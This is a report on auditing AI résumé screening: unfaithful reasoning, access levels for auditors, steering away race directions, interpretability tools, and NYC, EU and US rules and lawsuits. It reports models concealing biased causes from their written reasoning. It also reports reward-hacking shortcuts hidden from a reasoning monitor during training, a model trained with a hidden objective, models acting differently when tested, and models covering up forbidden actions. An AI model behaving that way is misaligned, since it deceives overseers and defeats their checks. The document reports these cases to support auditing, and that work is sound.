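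### Reasons that leave out the cause

Models' written reasons have proved a poor guide to bias in hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models screen résumés that differed only in signs of the applicant's race and sex. In the tests where GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly favoured one group, the researchers checked the models' reasons for mentions of race or sex, using a keyword search and a review by GPT-4o. Neither method found any.

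They then tried Claude 4 Sonnet, which had been trained to reason before answering. In one test, its interview rate was 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates. Its decision on 63 of the résumés changed with the applicant's race or sex, but it never acknowledged either in its reasoning. A few of those decisions may have changed by chance, but chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large.

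A model can leave out the cause of its decision without writing anything false. For example, it might assess the same CV, with six years of experience and no management role, under two different names. Under one name, it might write that the experience makes up for the missing management role, and under the other that the missing role is a concern despite the experience. Each reason looks sensible by itself, and only comparing the two shows that the model applied different standards.

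Models leave out more than race and sex, which developers may have trained them not to mention. The automated search by Arcuschin and colleagues, which reports only influences that a model mostly leaves out of its reasoning, found the preferences for Spanish speakers and for formally written loan applications.

Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more reliable on difficult tasks. If a model can't solve a mathematics problem without writing out several steps, its reasoning has to include the steps it uses. But it can judge a CV without writing any steps and still produce a plausible justification. Newer models also need to write down less. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6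 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Training can make the reasoning even less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of scoring well without doing the task, such as rigging the tests that a program has to pass. During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

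If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then every 1,000 shortcuts at the start became 1,260 by the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 112 to about 459. An inspector who read only the reasoning would have reported a great improvement. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably the cause.

The run was small, and Google did not use it for any product. It also had nothing to do with hiring, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a screening model would conceal a bias. But a vendor could easily make the same mistake. If a screening model writes that an applicant "sounds foreign", the vendor may train it to stop writing such things without changing its decisions, and so lose the best evidence of the bias.

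An inspector should therefore take seriously any reason that mentions race, but should not treat the absence of such reasons as a sign of fairness.

### What each level of access allows

An inspector who can't rely on a model's reasons needs other evidence, and how much they can get depends on what the developer lets them see. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that auditors need to see more than a model's answers. They distinguish three kinds of access:

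| Access | What an auditor can do with it | Example of a fault it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only ("black-box") | Run paired tests and other trial cases | A model that passes more applicants under one set of names |
| Parameters and internal activity ("white-box") | See what a model has registered about an applicant, alter it, and retrain the model to bring out hidden behaviour | A model that infers race from the name of a college |
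| Training data and documents ("outside-the-box") | Check what the developers trained the model to do, on which data, and what their own tests found | A health-risk score that predicts cost instead of need |

Documents are the easiest of these to use, since reading them may take no technical skill. But they describe what the developers meant to build, and the model may do something else.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that an auditor should at least be able to question the model, because the answers are direct evidence of how that particular system behaves. Questioning also works on any kind of model and can be done before the system has decided any real cases. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument that auditors should have the other kinds of access as well.

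Developers worry that wider access could leak trade secrets or the model itself. Casper and colleagues discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards against this. They also want auditors to state what access they had, because a finding of no bias is weaker evidence if the auditor could only query the model.

A hiring vendor that builds its screening tool on another developer's closed model can show an auditor its own instructions and test results, but not the model's internal activity. Only the developer can show that, and it may have no contract with the employer or the auditor.

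### Bias that appears when the prompt becomes realistic

Much of the evidence about bias in language models comes only from asking them questions and reading their answers, and it can mislead if the questions are too simple. In earlier tests, telling a model not to discriminate removed most of its bias. Karvonen and Marks tested whether this still worked when the prompt was more like one an employer would use.

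One study used 111 real résumés from information technology and varied the signs of race and sex. Every prompt told the model to screen candidates and included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. With nothing else in the prompt, four open models, whose parameters anyone can download, had racial gaps in interview rates of about 2 percentage points or less.

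The researchers then added to the prompt a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B, one of the open models, rose from 2 points to 11 in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. A gap of 11 points can fail the four-fifths rule. If a model selects 50% of Black candidates and 39% of White candidates for interview, the impact ratio for White candidates is 0.78, below the required 0.8.

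Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but the gaps returned when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (This last test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected almost everybody.) The gap reached 15 points for some combinations of model, company details and anti-bias instruction, and an employer could hardly have predicted which combinations would be safe.

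Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, though the gaps between the sexes were generally smaller. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's careers page caused the bias. They removed those phrases and tested the commercial models again, but the gaps stayed about the same size, so the cause remains unknown.

Removing names did not eliminate the bias. The researchers added one line to anonymous résumés, saying that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The open models favoured applicants linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

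The prompts were still simpler than real ones, and most lacked a detailed job description. The models are also old, and Vohra and Ravikiran found much smaller racial gaps in models from 2026. But whatever the size of the gap, a vendor that tests its model with a bare prompt has not tested it the way its clients will use it.

### How a direction can stand for race

Karvonen and Marks could not reliably remove the bias by rewording the prompt, so they changed the model's internal activity instead. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and recalculates the list in each of its layers. Nobody assigns meanings to these numbers, but the activations for texts about White people may differ from those for texts about Black people in a consistent way. That difference is a direction, just as "three steps east and four steps south" is a direction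 on a map.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers. Texts with White names average (15, 2) and texts with Black names average (12, 6). The difference is (3, −4), which has a length of 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length 1:

u = (0.6, −0.8)

A text's position along this direction is the sum of its two numbers, each multiplied by the corresponding number in u. The average for White names is 15 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.8 = 7.4, and the average for Black names is 12 × 0.6 − 6 × 0.8 = 2.4. The midpoint, b, is 4.9.

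The correction moves every applicant to that midpoint. If v is an applicant's activation and v·u is its position along the direction, the new activation is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

An applicant with the activation (11.5, 5) is at position 2.9 along u. The correction moves this applicant 2 units along u to (12.7, 3.4), which is at position 4.9. An applicant at 6.9 would move 2 units the other way, also to 4.9, so the model could no longer use this direction to distinguish the two applicants. Differences at right angles to u, which might reflect experience or skills, do not change.

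Real activations contain thousands of numbers. Karvonen and Marks also scaled each number's difference by how much that number usually varies, and applied the correction for race and sex in every layer and at every piece of text. They had first tried a simpler method that sets the position to zero, but it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. This may be because zero is well outside the usual range, which is 2.4 to 7.4 in the example, so the model would have to work with activations unlike any that occur in normal use.

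The correction usually brought the gaps in the four open models below 1 percentage point, and always below 2.5, including in prompts that gave company details and called for strict selection. The researchers found the directions using invented cases from Tamkin and colleagues, but the correction also worked on real résumés. It also reduced the bias from college names, which is evidence that the models were reacting to race and not only to the colleges' prestige or location.

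The models lost little ability. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, scores fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In settings where the models had not been biased, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8%.

The correction can also serve as a test. If moving everyone to the midpoint changes who gets an interview, the model was probably using race or something closely tied to it. This is stronger evidence than finding that a model encodes an applicant's race, since it may do so without using that information in its decisions.

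Karvonen and Marks cite a less successful attempt by Nguyen and Tan, whose changes to the inside of two smaller models cut racial bias by about half but worked poorly when the wording of the prompt changed. Karvonen and Marks's own study covered only Black and White applicants, and men and women. It did not look at age, where Bone and colleagues found a consistent bias. Karvonen and Marks also could not apply their correction to GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini, because they had no access to those models' internal activity.

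### Searching for a fault nobody has named

To find a direction for race, a researcher has to think of race first and collect examples of it, but an auditor may have no idea what is wrong with a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and other researchers, mostly at Anthropic, tested how well people could investigate a model without knowing what was wrong with it.

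Developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to score a language model's answers during post-training. The researchers invented 52 quirks that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a language model on documents describing these quirks and then trained it to exploit most of them. The model learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models, so it began to exploit the remaining quirks too, although no one had rewarded it for doing so.

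Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. The three teams that had the model's parameters and training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing answers, and used sparse autoencoders, tools that break the model's internal activity into parts with recognisable meanings.

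This supports the case for wider access, but there were only four teams, and the fourth may have differed from the others in skill or luck. The exercise also doesn't show how much the parameters helped and how much the training data did, because the successful teams had both. The data also contained documents that plainly described the quirks. When a screening model picks up a bias from old hiring decisions, no document describes the bias, although someone who counted the decisions by group might find it.

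A newer tool may reduce the need for the training data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to turn an activation into a written description, and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the description leaves out something important, the rebuilt activation will be less accurate, so training favours informative descriptions. When AI agents were tested on investigating a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without the training data.

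The descriptions sometimes include a user's sex or occupation when the model has worked it out from context. An auditor could learn that a screening model has inferred an applicant's sex from a CV with no name on it. But the training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods, and an auditor would have to do the same before accusing a vendor of discrimination.

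Auditors can also look at single neurons, the small units that add to a model's activations. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the neurons of specially trained models with those of the original versions, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the training had hidden. The approach might suit a screening tool that a vendor has built by further training an open model, because the original is available for comparison. In the same paper, using neurons to detect harmful text generally worked better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

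In the same study, Shone and Dunlap tested methods that developers sometimes use to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The tests concerned cybersecurity, so attempts to remove a bias might turn out differently. Still, if a vendor says it has trained a bias out of its model, an auditor has reason to look for that bias under other prompts.

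### The state of the tools in late 2026

Researchers once hoped to explain a whole network by breaking it into understandable parts. Such an explanation would let an auditor look for faults without guessing what they might be. Two leading teams have since moved away from that goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind announced that they were turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems they could solve more directly. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic, towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

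Lindsey's main reasons for studying models' internal activity are practical. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why. Models also write down less of their reasoning, so Anthropic wants monitors that read internal activity directly. It already runs some that translate this activity into text, but Lindsey does not consider these translation tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

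Some researchers still hope for a full explanation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts. Researchers could make sense of hardly any neurons in the last layer of an early image model. With ordinary improvements to the design and the same training data, Cammarata found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer made sense. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and knowing what each neuron responds to is still much less than knowing why a model rejected an applicant.

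Models may also act differently when they detect that they are being tested. Nanda and colleagues describe a case in which researchers exposed this by changing a model's internal activity.

These tools are most useful for studying hiring bias when an auditor already suspects a problem. A direction in the model's activations that represents race or age can help show whether the model uses that trait, and a written description of an activation can suggest what to test next. Neither tool can establish that a model has no bias, and auditors still need paired tests or outcome audits to confirm what they find.

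### Is the audited model the one in use?

Even a thorough audit covers only the system the auditor tested. Providers change their models, sometimes without changing the name, as Facchini found, and employers change the instructions. If a vendor had tested Mistral Small 24B with a bare prompt and a client had then added the text of Meta's careers page, the audit would have shown a gap of 2 points, while applicants faced a gap of 11. Someone could also remove an internal correction for race after the audit, through carelessness or to save money. Each new version of the model needs its own correction, because training changes the activations and may change the direction.

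An auditor with the model's files can check whether the employer's live system uses the same files by comparing their hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from the files that changes if any number in them changes. The auditor must also compare the instructions, the settings and any code that alters the model's activity, because the hash doesn't cover them.

An auditor who can only submit applications and see the decisions can keep a set of test applications and run them through the live system later to check whether the model has changed. If a new version decides 1% of applications differently, the chance that 500 test applications show no difference is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If it changes only one decision in 1,000, the chance is about 61%, so a small change could easily go unnoticed, especially one that affects a small group. These figures assume that the model always gives the same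 answer to the same application. If it doesn't, the auditor has to run each application several times and compare the selection rates.

The auditor can also draw a random sample of real decisions from the employer's records and put the same applications through the audited version. If the new decisions differ from the recorded ones more than repeated runs of one version differ from each other, the employer is probably using something other than the audited version. This works even if the vendor treats known test applications specially, but the employer must have kept the full text that the model received, including the instructions.

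## What inspection does the law require?

Many employers can let AI screen applicants without first checking it for bias, although discrimination itself is illegal. New York City was the first place in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). The European Union will impose wider duties from December 2027. Neither set of rules specifically requires paired tests or checks on whether several employers reject the same people.

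### New York City's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, enforced since July 2023, allows employers to use an automated tool to screen job applicants or employees for promotion only if an independent auditor has checked the tool within the past year. The auditor cannot have helped build or sell the tool and cannot work for the employer or the vendor, but the city keeps no list of approved auditors.

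The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the required audit, which is a simple check of outcomes. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and counts the people whose group is unknown. The employer then posts the results on its website. The required ratios do not cover age, so an audit could miss the bias against older applicants that Bone and colleagues found in language models.

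If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can miss a gap among the top scorers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is then 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and 80 of those are men, it selects 8% of the men and 2% of the women, a ratio of 0.25.

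The rule also requires no test of statistical significance. In the city's worked example, with 2,571 applicants, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.789, for Native American women. The tool selected seven of the 17 who applied, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90. The original gap has a z-score of about 0.9, far below the significance threshold of 1.96. An auditor could leave this group out of the ratios because it makes up less than 2% of the data, but would still have to publish its size and selection rate.

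The vendor in that example combines records from several employers. Companies may rely on an audit of combined records even if they hire for different positions, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to employers' questions. To rely on the audit, an employer must have contributed its own records, unless it is using the tool for the first time. Combined records cover more of a shared model's decisions than one employer's records would, but the average can hide gaps at individual employers, as it did for individual positions in the pymetrics data.

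The department tells employers that Local Law 144 requires no particular action after an audit, even if the result is bad, though other discrimination laws still apply. It also holds each employer, not the vendor, responsible for making sure that an audit takes place. If 200 employers share a faulty tool, each has to decide separately what to do about it.

### Employers who decide the law does not apply

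The rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose an employer ranks applicants using an AI score weighted at 30%, with experience and education at 35% each. The employer could argue that it doesn't need an audit because the AI score isn't the heaviest criterion, although a low score can still keep someone from getting an interview. If the AI score counted for 40% and the other two criteria for 30% each, the employer would need an audit.

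The department also excludes tools that search a CV database for people who have not applied for a specific job. Barcelona Activa and Jobindex, where researchers found gaps between women and men, use software in roughly this way.

Few companies have published audits. The Cybersecurity Law Report found results from only five in the law's first months (Fleischer-Black, *NYC AI Audit Law*). By early November 2024, Gerchick et al. (2025) had found 44 reports covering 116 audits, and audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. Some of the remaining companies may not use such tools in New York, but Cornell researchers found that some employers claim their tools fall outside the legal definition (PYMNTS, *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*). Many employers also lack data on applicants' race and sex.

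When an employer posts no audit, an outsider cannot tell whether it is breaking the law, uses no such tool or has decided that the law doesn't apply. Employers also have a reason to read the law narrowly, since publishing a low ratio could help someone sue them.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached the department responsible. City officials had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits.

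The city depends on complaints to find violations, and it asks people who complain to give the tool's name and type. Applicants who never learned that a tool had screened them can hardly do that. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. It can already impose fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day, so an employer that ignored the law for a year could owe more than $500,000.

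### The European Union's postponed duties

The EU AI Act classes many hiring tools as high-risk. Its duties for them were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* lists employment among the fields affected.

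The amendment left the main duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight unchanged, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). The amendment also didn't delay the Act's general duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, which took effect in August 2026. An employer that interviews applicants with a chatbot may therefore already have to tell them it is an AI system, even though the duties to control bias have not begun.

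Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, the provider of a high-risk system, usually the vendor, must examine the training data for possible biases and monitor the system's performance for as long as customers use it. The Act sets no minimum impact ratio, and providers of hiring systems can assess their own compliance without an outside auditor. New York requires more specific measurements and more independent auditors.

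The EU's approach suits tools that many employers share, because the vendor can monitor the results for all its clients, though not for a rival vendor's clients.

The amendment may make bias easier to measure. According to Orrick, it widens the legal basis under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation for processing personal data to detect bias. Vendors could then keep more complete records of which groups applicants belong to, if applicants are willing to share that information.

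The law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), she calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has mainly gained time. The delay also lets vendors sell hiring tools in Europe for another 16 months without meeting these duties.

### Federal retreat and state rules

Under US law, a hiring practice can be illegal if it has a disparate impact, meaning that it disproportionately excludes a protected group, even if nobody intended this. Adverse impact is common evidence in such cases. This matters especially for AI because a model can produce a racial gap that nobody intended. The pymetrics models produced such a gap even though they weren't given applicants' race.

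*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies in April 2025 to give disparate-impact enforcement a lower priority. The order does not repeal the discrimination statutes, and private lawsuits continue.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has also deleted its guidance on adverse impact from AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In that guidance, the commission had told employers to check a tool's effect on their own applicants, whatever the vendor had found elsewhere, as JD Supra's *EEOC Releases New AI Guidance* notes. An employer that relies only on a pooled New York audit has not checked the tool's effect on its own applicants.

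Several states have passed their own rules. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has prohibited discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use AI in those decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Mills adds that a discriminatory effect is enough to break the law. Illinois employers therefore have a reason to measure their impact ratios, but the law does not require an audit.

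California's AI employment rules took effect in October 2025. Littler's *California approves landmark AI employment regulations* lists record-keeping, testing for bias and greater liability for vendors among the requirements. Littler adds that employers can use evidence of their checks in their defence, so the rules may encourage testing more than they require it. According to JD Supra's *California’s Wait Is Nearly Over*, the final rules left out a proposed definition of adverse impact, so testers have no agreed threshold to apply.

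Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut employers have been unable to defend themselves against a discrimination claim by pointing out that they used an automated tool. The state's human rights commission may consider whether they tested the tool for bias, according to Mills, but testing doesn't guarantee protection. From October 2027, employers must also disclose a tool's trade name, its purpose, the categories of data it uses and how it assesses people. The trade name could be particularly useful, because an applicant rejected by ten employers might learn that eight of them used the same product.

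Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026. According to Mills, the new law requires developers and users to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The old law set the same standard, so this description may leave out some of what changed.

| Rule | What someone must check | Who does it | How often | Coverage of a shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Impact ratios by sex and race | Independent auditor | Yearly | Can be an average across employers |
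| EU, from December 2027 | Training data and performance in use | Vendor | Throughout use | All clients of one product |
| California | Bias, with no set measure | Employer or vendor | No set interval | No required check across employers |
| Illinois and Connecticut | No compulsory measurement | Nobody in particular | No set interval | No required check across employers |

### Can applicants sue the vendor?

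Derek Mobley says that employers using AI tools from Workday, a company that sells human-resources software, rejected him for more than 100 positions. He sued Workday rather than the employers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, he argues that the company acted as the employers' "agent", according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). In July 2024 the court allowed the discrimination claims to proceed on this basis. If the argument succeeds, a single lawsuit could address a tool's effects at hundreds of employers. Otherwise, applicants may have to sue employers one at a time, with only a few decisions as evidence in each case.

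In May 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave preliminary approval for a collective action by applicants aged 40 or over, which lets people join the age claim without bringing separate cases. Bloomberg Government describes the standard at this stage as a low bar. Mobley met it by alleging a unified policy, the use of Workday's AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants". The court noted that Workday could later ask it to split up the collective by presenting evidence that the applicants' situations were too different. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

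The plaintiffs also want to represent nationwide classes of applicants in claims about race, sex, age and disability. A week before their motion was due in January 2026, they asked for six more months, arguing that Workday had handed over documents late or incompletely. The US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) questioned whether their lawyers could adequately represent so many people. In June the plaintiffs won a ruling that their claims under California law could proceed because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

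On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed the nationwide classes and asked the court to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings and reports that Judge Rita Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools are biased.

Workday argues, among other things, that there was no single tool. Two companies built the three disputed features using different training data, and each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. One feature compares a CV with a job advertisement, another measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday adds that employers make the final decisions, so the court would have to examine Workday's role job by job.

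This is a serious objection, because even tools from one vendor can have different effects in different jobs, as the pymetrics models did. But those tools could still share a fault. If one feature always lowered the scores of applicants with long careers, every employer that turned it on would have the same problem, even if they weighted it differently.

Workday also argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the age collective. An applicant usually cannot find out whether an AI scored them without records from the employer or vendor. The plaintiffs' expert did not give an opinion on whether the tools caused the rejections, and did not analyse age because the plaintiffs' data from Workday contain no ages. An outcome audit of these records would have the same problem.

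Finally, Workday points to the employers named in the plaintiffs' statements. Of these, 112 had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 had not, yet the applicants reported rejection or silence from both groups. This comparison is weak evidence without success rates. If employers without the feature rejected 95% of applicants and those with it rejected 97%, applicants would see mostly rejections from both groups, but their chance of success would be 40% lower with the feature.

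In another lawsuit, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, the plaintiffs allege that Eightfold profiles and scores applicants without adequately disclosing this to them. Mills says the allegation raises questions under consumer-reporting law. More disclosure could help applicants discover that a tool scored them.

### Proposals for wider inspection

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers make hiring algorithms more transparent and create new ways for independent researchers to study them. They also propose testing each position separately. New York would not need a new statistic to do this, because its auditors already calculate impact ratios.

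Such audits need better records of applicants' race, which was missing for most people in the pymetrics data. Employers had decided whether pymetrics could collect it. A regulator could require employers to ask applicants their race and let them decline to answer.

Measuring each position separately can threaten privacy. If only one Native American woman applies for a job, publishing her group's selection rate reveals whether she passed. Employers could instead give the detailed figures to a regulator and publish only totals for larger groups. The regulator would also need to allow for results that are due to chance.

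To see how far a fault could spread, regulators could also monitor how many employers share each vendor and base model. Suppose five vendors handle 50%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 10% of all applications. The chance that two randomly chosen applications go through the same vendor is

0.5² + 0.2² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.32

If the two largest vendors use the same base model and the others each use a different one, the chance that both applications reach the same base model is

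0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52

A count of vendors alone would therefore understate the sharing. New York employers don't have to name the vendor or the base model in their published audit results, so those results are a poor source for this calculation. The measure also shows only how widely a fault could spread, so regulators would still need decision records to find out whether there was a fault and whether it made different employers reject the same people.

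Researchers could do that work if they had access to the records. Bommasani and colleagues' access ended on 31 December 2025, but their contract with pymetrics is evidence that a vendor can protect its trade secrets without blocking independent research. Vendors may have better reason to withhold the models themselves, since a leak could help competitors copy them. But for most outcome audits, researchers need the decisions, not the model's parameters.

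Tracking applicants across vendors is harder to do safely. Pymetrics gave each applicant a unique ID, but separate vendors would need a common code to recognise the same person. A leak could expose someone's race or disability along with their history of rejected applications. Keeping the data in a secure facility and studying only a sample of people could reduce the risk.

Researchers have to sample people rather than applications. If they pick 10% of applications at random, they have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of including all four applications from a person who made four. If they pick 10% of people and keep every application those people made, they have the complete history of one person in ten.

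The cost of inspection depends heavily on what counts as one system. The European Commission estimates that certain high-risk systems will each cost €23,850 to €40,400 to bring into compliance with the AI Act, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*. If the whole pymetrics platform counted as one system, the higher figure would come to about one cent per application across its 4.2 million applications. If each of its 555 models counted separately, it would come to about €5 per application. A small vendor with one system and 2,000 applications would pay €12 to €20 per application. A rule meant to control widely shared models could therefore make it harder for smaller vendors to compete.
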